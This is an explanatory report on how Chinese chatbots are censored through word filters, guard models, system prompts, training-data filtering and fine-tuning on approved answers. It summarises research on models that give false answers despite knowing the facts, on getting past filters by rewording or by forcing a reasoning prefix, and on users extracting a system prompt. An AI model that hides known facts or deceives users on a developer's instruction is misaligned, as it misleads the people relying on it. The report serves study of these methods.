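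A better reason to keep a word list is speed. When a scandal breaks, an engineer can add the names of those involved within minutes, while retraining, testing and releasing a model takes days at best. China Media Project points out that developers can guide a model on their own website or app as events unfold, but they can't update a copy that a user has downloaded and runs at home.

Companies also already had the staff and the word lists. In the 2000s, the Great Firewall, the system that controls traffic between China and the rest of the internet, cut connections when it detected sensitive keywords in unencrypted web traffic. According to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, Chinese blogs, forums, email providers and chat apps were all filtering content automatically by the end of that decade.

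TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, was one of these programs. Knockel, Crandall and Saia, whose 2011 research Ablove and colleagues cite, found that it both filtered and monitored conversations, and did most of the filtering on the user's own computer. WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had a subtler system, which Ruan and colleagues showed in 2016 could block a message for a combination of words even if none of them was forbidden alone. A rule that blocks only messages containing both "Tiananmen" and "1989" can let through a tourist's question about opening hours. By 2018 WeChat was also filtering images.

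The chatbots' input filters seem to descend directly from earlier word-list filters. Ablove and colleagues found a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself in every query that a service blocked at input or that Baidu-Chat blocked just before a search.

### Qihoo 360's design

The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 revealed its keyword filter at the launch of its language model in June 2023, according to Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* in ChinaTalk. A flowchart of the system then circulated on the social network Weibo, and Mind Matters' *China's Chatbot Toes the Party Line* describes the flowchart.

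The software first checks the user's message for sensitive words and ends the chat if it finds any. If the message passes, the model writes an answer, and the software applies the same test to it. Answers that pass go to the user, but the company keeps monitoring them for "risky words", and human reviewers, some of them contractors, also read outputs. Qihoo 360 said it updated its word list every ten minutes and shared it with the government's internet regulator. The later national standard calls for only weekly updates.

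Nothing in this design comes from alignment research. In 2005, a forum operator could have run all of it except the language model. The main expense is probably paying people to keep the list current and read what gets through.

Ending the chat over one word is also a blunt design, because it annoys users with innocent questions and shows everyone else what the company is hiding. In 2023, when New York Times reporters asked Baidu's Ernie what happened on 4 June 1989, the chatbot similarly restarted and suggested a different topic.

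Some companies seem to have relied heavily on filters in those early years. An employee of a Beijing start-up, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, said in 2024 that the company put a lot of effort into filtering because its model had almost no restrictions on its answers, though "filtering" could include filtering the training data. Yu's tests from the same year give a clearer example. The downloadable version of Yi, from the start-up 01.AI, appeared uncensored, unlike the company's hosted Yi-large.

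### Words or meanings?

If a filter can recognise a forbidden idea in any wording, the wrapper is a much stronger tool than Qihoo 360's list. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports that in November 2025 testers asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights in Traditional Chinese and watched it begin answers and then delete them. The word "strike" sometimes passed and sometimes didn't, and Gazzetta concludes that the filter blocks certain meanings, whatever words express them.

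It identifies four boundaries. DeepSeek would discuss social pressure as a technical problem but not as a threat to rulers, and strikes but not lasting organisations such as independent unions. It would explain how a complaint channel works but not the cynical motives behind it, and would discuss demands for better pay but not for a change to the political system. The pattern is plausible, because a government worried about organised opposition would care more about a union than about a walkout.

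The examples don't show how the blocking works, though, because the blocked text in each pair differs from the permitted text in vocabulary as well as framing. One blocked passage contains the phrase "regime collapse", and another mentions independent trade unions and an "uncontrolled collective force". The permitted versions contain none of these phrases, so a list of word combinations like WeChat's would sort them the same way. To tell whether vocabulary or framing triggered the blocking, a tester would have to keep the sensitive words the same and change only what the text says about them. Gazzetta also gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often its rules failed.

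Gazzetta found, as did Ablove and colleagues, that rewording can get blocked material past the filters. This is evidence against the claim that DeepSeek blocks meanings regardless of wording.

The NDSS results on translation also suggest that the filters match words. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same queries at the input stage in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. A filter based on meaning should treat a question and its translation similarly, while separate word lists for each language would easily come to differ.

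Still, the best evidence for word lists concerns input checks in March 2025, while Gazzetta observed output retraction eight months later. DeepSeek could have added a guard model in between, or had one checking outputs all along. Traffic from two other services contains hints of something more elaborate than a word list. Doubao's server attached a risk code between 0 and 13 to conversations, and every block came with one of four of these codes. Baidu-Chat had a safety flag with three values. A classifier that sorts text into categories would produce codes like these, but so could a word list with categories.

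### Guard models and system prompts

A company can download a filter that takes account of context for free instead of building one. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models label a prompt or an answer as safe, controversial or unsafe and assign it to one of several fixed categories, such as violence, sexual content and "politically sensitive topics". One version labels an answer token by token while the main model is still generating it, which avoids most of the rereading described above.

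The political category is narrower than its name. Alibaba defines it as the deliberate spread of demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, so an accurate account of 1989 shouldn't count. A censor who wants to block accurate accounts would have to train the guard model further on examples labelled accordingly. That is routine work. Companies have trained text classifiers for decades to catch spam, and the Chinese standard already expects every provider to have classifiers for its list of risks. (Developers can also derive the labelled examples from written principles, which is a more recent idea.)

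A guard model makes finer distinctions than a word list, but it requires running a neural network on every message, its mistakes are harder to predict, and it can't detect references to a new scandal until somebody retrains it or adds a rule. A company therefore has good reason to run both.

A system prompt takes even less work. An employee can write "Describe the events of June 1989 only in the government's terms" in a minute, and the instruction then applies to every conversation. Unlike a word list or a guard model, it can make the chatbot give the official account in the user's language. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company removed the instruction and blamed one employee, who had been able to change the chatbot's political answers without retraining the model.

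The method depends on the model following instructions. A base model would do this poorly, and a model with strong contrary habits may comply only some of the time. Users also often get chatbots to reveal their instructions, as they did with Grok, which embarrasses a censor who wanted to be discreet.

### Alibaba's filter for Apple

Because a wrapper doesn't change a model's weights, one company can in principle censor another company's model. Apple seemed to be planning exactly this for China. In February 2025, MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* summarised a Bloomberg story that Alibaba was building software for Apple devices to analyse and modify the output of Apple's own models, as Chinese law required. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, quoted in Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report*, called Alibaba "the censorship layer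 for China".

The plan included a way to keep the censorship current. According to 9to5Mac, the government could request changes through Alibaba, and a device with an outdated model would switch off its AI features until it downloaded the new one. Without such a mechanism, a company can't correct software on a user's own device when the political line shifts.

Apple had hoped to launch the service as early as May 2025, but the Cyberspace Administration of China registered it only in July 2026. A month later, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. The report, published in The Standard as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*, said it was unclear how this model would work alongside Alibaba's Qwen.

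Developers in China could try Apple Intelligence in early November, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026). The public release is due in December. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that iPhones sold in mainland China download a local filter and stay on the Chinese version even when taken abroad. Requests that need a server go to machines in China. The government must also approve ongoing updates to the models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

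So Apple kept the filter, which runs on the device much as TOM-Skype's did, but it added a new model instead of only filtering its existing ones. Reuters gives a commercial reason, which is that Apple has more control over its product in China with its own model. A new model would also fit the national standard, which on a plain reading tests what a model writes before any filter is applied. Neither Apple nor the regulator has explained the decision, so it is weak evidence that a filter alone wasn't enough.

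### What a filter adds to an imperfect model

A calculation shows why a company would want both a trained model and a filter. Suppose the model gives an unacceptable answer to 10% of political questions and the output filter catches 95% of those answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the user sees an unacceptable answer to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of political questions, or one in 200. To get the same result by training alone, the company would have to cut the model's error rate by a factor of twenty.

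The filter also blocks acceptable answers by mistake. Suppose the service receives a million questions a day, of which 10,000 are political, and 1,000 of its answers are unacceptable. A filter that catches 950 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable answers would also block about 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten for every correct block. A censor with no commercial worries might accept that, but a company with competitors and a regulator that limits refusals would look for a more precise filter, which makes word combinations and guard models worth using.

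One in 200 is probably too optimistic, because the model's failures and the filter's are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that four fifths of the model's errors are easy to detect, such as an answer that contains "June Fourth massacre", and the rest are hard, such as a sympathetic story about a student who never came home that spring. A filter that catches 99% of the easy errors and 79% of the hard ones catches 95% overall. The company then fine-tunes the model, which removes mostly easy errors because those are the ones its staff thought of. If the model still makes errors in 10% of cases and half of those errors are hard, the filter misses 11% of them. The user then sees an unacceptable answer in 1.1% of cases, more than twice the original estimate.

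The two layers can also miss the same events from the start. If the same team writes the training examples and the word list, both will omit any event the team forgets, and any new event until somebody notices. A company can reduce the overlap by building the filter around its model's known mistakes, and could then do better than one in 200. To find out, it would have to test the model and the filter together, because separate scores don't show how often both fail on the same question.

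## What does filtering the training data achieve?

A company that filters its training data well enough might need less censorship later. But widely known facts are hard to filter out because they appear in so many documents.

### How a filter sorts documents

The easiest filter to apply is a list of web domains. A company can drop every page from the BBC or Chinese Wikipedia by checking only the address. The Chinese standard's 5% limit on illegal content also applies to whole sources, so companies have a reason to accept or reject text domain by domain.

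But people copy text from one site to another. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset taken from the web, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of the documents they found came from a known government or news domain. A blacklist of foreign news sites would presumably also miss copies of banned articles on other sites.

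A keyword filter finds copies on any site, but keywords can be ambiguous. The usual Chinese name for the 1989 crackdown is "six four", which can also describe a sixty-forty split.

A classifier can use context to tell such meanings apart. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined keywords with a classifier to remove biology text that might help somebody make a weapon. A language model extracted the key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A censor could do the same with a collection of banned articles. About 92% of the corpus contained fewer than two of these terms per document and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then scored the rest and removed the worst. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

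### How many documents survive

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt built a classifier to recognise text that had passed through Chinese censorship. Their censored examples came from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows Chinese rules, and their uncensored examples came from Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier was right 99.98% of the time on further articles from the same two encyclopedias. It did worse on news, labelling 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of New York Times articles as uncensored. A censor could use the same classifier to filter training data, keeping the text it labels as censored and deleting the rest.

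Suppose a corpus of 10 million Chinese documents includes 10,000 that describe the 1989 shootings, and the classifier is as accurate on this corpus as it was on news. It deletes 87% of the forbidden documents and, by mistake, 7% of the others. Suppose also that a keyword list catches 90% of the forbidden documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The company can use either filter alone, or delete only the documents that both flag.

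| Filter | Forbidden documents left | Harmless documents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 1,300 | 699,300 |
| Keywords alone | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Keywords, then classifier | 2,170 | 6,993 |

The last row assumes that the two filters make their mistakes independently. Together they keep nearly all the harmless text but leave 2,170 accounts of the shootings, and a model could probably learn the outline of the event from far fewer. A classifier trained on this one subject should do better than one that learned a general style, but even a filter that missed only 1% of the accounts would leave 100.

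The company would also have to filter text in other languages, because a Chinese chatbot that learned about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown in English may well be able to describe it in Chinese, although models don't carry every fact from one language to another. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training datasets, holds about ten times as many English pages as Chinese ones, according to *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026).

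A company could pass the official data checks with any of these filters. The manual check in the Chinese standard allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. A sample of that size would contain about four accounts of the shootings if drawn from the unfiltered corpus, and about one if drawn after the least effective filter. Other kinds of illegal content also count towards the 160, but the political material is such a small part of the corpus that the check gives a company little reason to remove all of it.

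### Adding approved text

A censor can also leave the unwanted documents in place and try to outweigh them with approved text. The People's Daily offers its "mainstream values corpus" for this purpose. In September 2026 the compilers of another curated collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, announced version 4.0. Cowhig, who translated the announcement, guesses that they leave out ideologically suspect material. They also have a nonpolitical reason to curate, because good Chinese text is scarce in the web archives. The government seems to have foreign models in mind as well. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, reports that Beijing plans to produce high-quality training data and export it.

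Waight and colleagues tested what approved text does to a model. They took Llama 2, a model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates
- random web text

Each model received the same English-language assistant training and then answered 144 questions about Chinese politics. The model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

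Training on 64,000 documents produced clear differences. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web text both answered yes. The model trained on scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese.

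A model that had already seen a lot of Chinese text would probably need more than 6,400 articles. Still, ordinary pre-training on newspaper articles changed the political tone of the answers without any preference data or written principles.

The experiment didn't test whether the model forgot anything. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to overwrite knowledge by having a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and mixing the results into the training text. This added no clear benefit to filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers, each rewritten separately, didn't form a coherent false account. Official propaganda is far more coherent because many newspapers repeat the same phrases, and Waight and colleagues think this consistency makes it easier for a model to learn. So a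 censor might have more success with false history than O'Brien and colleagues had with false biology. But the model would have learned the official account alongside the true one, and it could give either in its answers.

### What developers have disclosed

The companies have published very little about political filtering, with the exception of DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model. DeepSeek wrote that it had filtered out contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures, and blamed this for slightly weaker results on a set of moral questions that mainly reflect American values. That description could refer to the events of 1989 or to American arguments about guns and abortion.

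*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filters against auto-generated and templated web pages, which can make a model worse, but doesn't mention a political filter in its account of the data. It also describes a larger multilingual corpus that should capture more obscure knowledge from different cultures, which sounds like the opposite of the V2 policy. DeepSeek may still have a political filter, because Chinese rules require it to filter its data.

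Companies elsewhere aren't much more open about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned removing harmful content from pre-training data, but none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

### Censorship that arrives with the web

A model can also pick up political bias that its developer didn't intend, because governments have already shaped much of the web. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for documents that shared long sequences of words with any of 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts or 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They found 3.1 million such documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions,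 the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Counting by domain gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched the addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb, another large public training dataset, and found that the outlets supplied 0.2% of its Chinese pages. Copying would produce a gap of about this size, since 12% of 1.64% is also 0.2%. The close match is partly luck, because the datasets and the lists of outlets differ.

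State media supply a far larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Li and colleagues count every government's media, from independent public broadcasters to outlets such as the American-funded Radio Free Asia, so the Uyghur figure doesn't measure the Chinese government's share.

State media make up a small and shrinking share of the English-language web, at 0.19% of pages in 2025. But the share of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase occurred because independent broadcasters began to block the crawlers that collect training data. The United States' foreign broadcasters also moved into the "controlled" category in 2025. Under the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Newspapers that block AI companies from using their work may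 therefore increase the share of training data that comes from governments that make theirs freely available.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly whether it included Chinese state text. They gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state text was therefore probably in their training data.

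They then asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese version about half the time. Results were similar when an AI judged answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers about a government also tended to be more favourable in its own language if its press was less free.

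None of these comparisons isolates the effect of state media. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China for other reasons, and a model may adapt its answers to the likely reader. The Llama 2 experiment still makes state media a plausible explanation, because the researchers controlled the training text.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to separate the effect of censorship from that of language by comparing Chinese written in two scripts. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones and have had a freer internet. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects and 491 neutral nouns, ten times in each script, with otherwise identical wording.

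The effect is strongest in one pair of ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs. ChatGPT described camps, surveillance and genocide when it answered in Traditional characters, but festivals and dances when it answered in Simplified characters. The Simplified answer ended with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han Chinese.

The totals are less clear. For four of the seven models, the classifier labelled significantly more answers as censored in Simplified than in Traditional. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on the neutral nouns, which suggests some other cause. The two Claude models showed the reverse pattern, with almost no Simplified answers labelled as censored but a substantial share of Traditional ones. Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of bias in all seven models, but they count any significant difference in refusals, in either direction, as potential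 evidence. Together, the models refused more often in Traditional (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), which mainland censorship does not easily explain.

A censor gets this inherited bias without extra work, but it is far too weak to make a chatbot comply with the state's requirements. It makes some answers more favorable to the government and others vaguer, but it doesn't reliably stop a model from describing what happened in 1989.

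### Do censored models lack the facts?

The best test of whether Chinese companies have removed political knowledge from their models comes from research on honesty. Casademunt and colleagues needed models that give false answers despite having learned the correct ones, so they used censored Chinese models. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They also compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers and had a second model check them.

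The researchers then tried several ways to make the Qwen models more truthful. The clearest result came from a smaller Qwen3 model, whose answers normally revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After further training on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the sensitive topics, its answers revealed 73%. The new examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The models could also recognise many of their own false answers when asked to check them, and Qwen3-32B did this almost as well as an uncensored model.

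Larger models followed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty at first, and much higher when the researchers asked these questions differently.

The remaining 27% of facts aren't good evidence of filtering, because even an honest answer leaves some things out. But Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so they could have missed a subject that Alibaba had removed completely.

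DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are built on the same base model, so they share a pre-training corpus. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and tested them on V3, which censored 1,344 (13%). This exaggerates the gap between the models, because the prompts were chosen for being censored by R1. But their shared pre-training data can't explain the gap, so most of R1's censorship on these prompts must come from later steps. GLM-5.3 Flash's frank answer to Ozerov about human rights suggests that its developer didn't filter out that subject either.

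### Could a better filter make a model ignorant?

The leftover knowledge might only show that Chinese companies filter carelessly. The best reason to think that a determined censor could do better comes from experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), with and without filtering. Their strictest filter didn't use the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main corpus. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they weren't shown answer options to compare. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning didn't fall.

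O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid those methods, but it left the filtered models ignorant of the biology. This durability matters for a Chinese company that publishes its weights, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model. Casademunt and colleagues recovered facts from Qwen3 by training it on data about other subjects.

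Any large developer could use this method. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek-V4's corpus, at over 32 trillion tokens, is about 58 times larger than the one filtered, so the same process would take about a week on 1,000 chips.

Filtering would probably work less well on a famous political event than on advanced virology, which appears mostly in technical writing with its own vocabulary. The events of 1989 also turn up in memoirs, film reviews, travel guides, histories of trade sanctions and biographies of people who fled. Many of these mention the shootings only once, so a rule that removes a document only if it contains two listed terms would miss them.

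The knowledge a political censor wants to hide is also much simpler than the knowledge needed to modify a virus, which nobody could learn from one sentence. "The army shot hundreds of protesters in Beijing in June 1989" contains most of what the censor wants to hide, so missing a few documents weakens the censorship more. Filtering should work much better on obscure subjects, such as a village protest or an imprisoned lawyer who appears in a dozen articles. No published experiment has tested filtering on either well-known events or obscure subjects like these.

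A thorough political filter would also delete more useful text than a biology filter. A blocklist that included the names of leaders and party bodies would remove much of the text about China's history, political system, law and business. The Chinese standard requires a chatbot to answer questions about the first two, and customers expect it to know about the others. Tests like those of O'Brien and colleagues, which measured general knowledge mostly on subjects far from biology, would largely miss this loss. The equivalent for a political filter would be to test a model on chemistry and ignore its knowledge of modern China.

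Filtering can even make censorship harder. A chatbot whose training data never described the Tank Man photograph may not recognise that it should refuse a question about it, and may invent an answer. The company could fine-tune the chatbot on approved answers to teach it which subjects to avoid, but those examples would have to mention the subjects that the filter had removed. Filtering also can't account for changes after training, such as an official falling from favour when the model has already been trained on text praising them.

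Web search weakens the method further. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the model the relevant passage with each one, as a search tool would. Models trained on filtered data then answered well, so a company that filters its data still needs a wrapper if its chatbot can search the web.

Search can also help the censor. Li and colleagues tested models on territorial disputes and found that giving them articles from a country's state media moved their answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. A company that limits its chatbot's searches to approved outlets could get some of the benefit of training on an approved corpus without doing any training.

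## What does fine-tuning on approved answers achieve, and what does it cost?

Chinese models still contain many of the facts their makers want to hide, so something after pre-training must stop the models from revealing these facts. The obvious candidate is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on approved answers.

### How the training changes an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In SFT, the developer takes a question $x$ and a wanted answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

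$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is large if the model gives the next token of the wanted answer a low probability, and close to zero if that probability is close to one.

For example, the approved answer to the Tiananmen question might be a refusal. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, recorded a refusal from R1 that began "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and suggested talking about maths or coding. If a model without political training gives "Sorry" a 0.1% chance of being the first word, that word adds −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9 to the loss. Once training has raised its chance to 95%, it adds only 0.05. Most of the later words need less training, because a stock apology is easy to continue.

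An approved account of 1989 requires changes at many more points. Suppose the approved text says that the army restored order. Before fine-tuning, the model might give "fired" a 40% chance of following the words "the army", and "restored" 1%. If training raises "restored" to 60%, all other words share the remaining 40%. If they keep their old proportions, "fired" falls to about 16%, even though the training example doesn't contain that word.

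Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only makes the model more likely to reproduce the given text after the given question. Its loss has no term for politics, truth, or answers the model should avoid, whereas preference optimization also uses a worse answer. The company needs the change to carry over to questions outside the training data, but we can't tell from the formula whether it will.

### Hardware and money

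Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Along with each weight, the usual software stores a gradient and several running values. This takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, which is more than a single ordinary graphics card can hold.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, avoids most of this. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

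$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The method works only if the needed change is much simpler than the model, which seems likely when the change is to refuse more questions. The frozen weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, or about a third of that when compressed to four bits, so a small team can fine-tune the model on one good gaming graphics card.

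Free libraries such as LLaMA-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL and PEFT handle the training. An engineer supplies a file of questions and answers and a page of settings. This takes some Python and some debugging, but no knowledge of alignment research.

By a rough estimate, the computing would cost little even for a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. The Chinese standard recommends at least 6,200 safety examples. If each has 500 tokens and the company trains on the set three times, the model processes 9.3 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 3.9 × 10¹⁸ in all. An Nvidia H800 chip running at a realistic 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need less than four hours. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for this chip, so one run would cost about $7. Mixing in 200,000 ordinary examples, which keeps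 the safety examples at the recommended 3% of the total, raises that to about $240, or $2,400 for ten attempts.

Labor costs more than computing. If an employee spends ten minutes writing and checking each answer, 6,200 answers take over 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The company could instead have another model draft the answers, with a political instruction in its system prompt, and pay employees only to check them.

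Larger models need more equipment. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its weights alone don't fit in the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. *R1dacted* describes retraining a model of that size as beyond academic budgets, but a company that built such a model already has the machines. DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, which includes an experimental predecessor and $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data.

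### R1 and the smaller models trained from it

It's impossible to isolate the effect of SFT in R1, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning, including a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. But DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on material produced by or for another. It fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, each on about 800,000 examples from R1's own training. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these models.

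The two Llama models are the more useful test because Meta had no obvious reason to make Llama follow the Chinese government's line, whereas Alibaba may have given its Qwen models some political training or data. If the Llama versions refuse questions about 1989 that the original Llama answers, the refusals must come from the fine-tuning.

*R1dacted* set out to measure this. The researchers drew up 96 sensitive categories from 1,965 articles in the archive of deleted Chinese articles that Qiu and colleagues also used. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and they extracted many more from Reddit and Twitter. The researchers discarded any prompt that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as harmful, then ran the rest through a downloaded copy of R1, without DeepSeek's website filters. The 10,030 prompts that R1 censored became the test set.

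Nearly 90% of GPT-4o's questions were in that set, so R1's censorship was easy to notice. In 97.3% of cases R1 gave a stock answer full of praise for China, and in the rest it refused. It also left out the reasoning it normally prints before an answer.

The distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts, and the larger Llama version had the lowest rate. These figures suggest that SFT passed on hardly any of R1's censorship.

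Three other tests disagree. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) examined three of the Qwen versions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined the larger Llama version. The search company Perplexity also examined the larger Llama version and published its result on the page for its retrained model, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*.

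| Source | Distilled models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1dacted* | All six | 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored | 0.15% to 0.30% censored |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Communist Party | 25% to 44% refused, 60% to 75% answered without reasoning |
| Rager and colleagues | Llama 70B | Subjects that the model itself listed as forbidden | Refused subjects such as Taiwan, protests and human rights |
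| Perplexity | Llama 70B | Over 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages | Score of 80.53 for evasive or sanitised answers |

The choice of questions explains part of the gap. *R1dacted* found that OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of the prompts in what appears to be the main collection Cyberey and Evans used, because many asked for something harmful. Some of the refusals may therefore have nothing to do with China. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the missing reasoning, because the Qwen versions skipped it on at most 5% of ordinary harmful prompts, compared with 60% to 75% of the political ones.

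A more likely explanation is the format of the prompt. The distilled models start an answer with a marker that opens their reasoning, and the next token largely determines whether any reasoning follows. Cyberey and Evans ended the prompt at the marker, whereas DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after it, which makes the model reason. *R1dacted* found that the original R1, when forced to start reasoning, gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. If the software used in *R1dacted* also added the line break for the distilled models, it would have removed most of the censorship before the test began. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the same Llama model scoring 80.53 in one test and 0.15% in another.

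Rager and colleagues' results are the most informative because they tested both DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.3-70B and the original. They had each model list sensitive subjects, write six requests about each one, and respond to those requests. They counted a subject as refused if at least half the attempts failed. The original Llama answered on the Chinese political subjects that DeepSeek's version refused, while both refused requests about fraud or weapons. DeepSeek says it only fine-tuned the original, so supervised fine-tuning can add political refusals to a model that didn't have them.

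The examples that taught the model approved answers may have been a small part of the fine-tuning data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, only 177,812 of the 804,745 examples were general, and the rest covered maths, code, science and logic. The general examples were short and made up about 6% of the text. DeepSeek doesn't mention political examples, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the general examples concerned Taiwan or Tiananmen.

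DeepSeek took part of the general data from the fine-tuning set of its older model V3, which didn't print reasoning. It added reasoning to the answers for some kinds of request, but not for simple ones such as "hello". If the approved political answers also went in unchanged, the new models would have learned to give them without reasoning first, as R1 and its distilled versions do. Rager and colleagues found the reasoning missing in 96% of the Llama version's refusals. Removing the reasoning from answers to 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals, so its absence is mostly a sign of the training and only a minor cause of the refusals.

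### Does fine-tuning create censorship or only copy it?

The SFT loss depends on the text of the answer, and an official can write that text as well as a model can. This gives little support to the argument that SFT merely copied censorship created by some more advanced method, even though DeepSeek was already producing censored models when it built the distilled versions.

A second experiment in *R1dacted* tests the argument more directly. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning problems and added between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. They then asked each model 200 other questions about Taiwan. The model trained with 30 censored answers gave censored answers to 191 of them, or 95.5%.

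They also compared three ways of choosing just ten examples:

| Ten added examples | Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| Random selection of R1's stock answers | 82.0% |
| Stock answers on ten different aspects of Taiwan | 84.5% |
| The same refusal sentence for every question | 98.5% |

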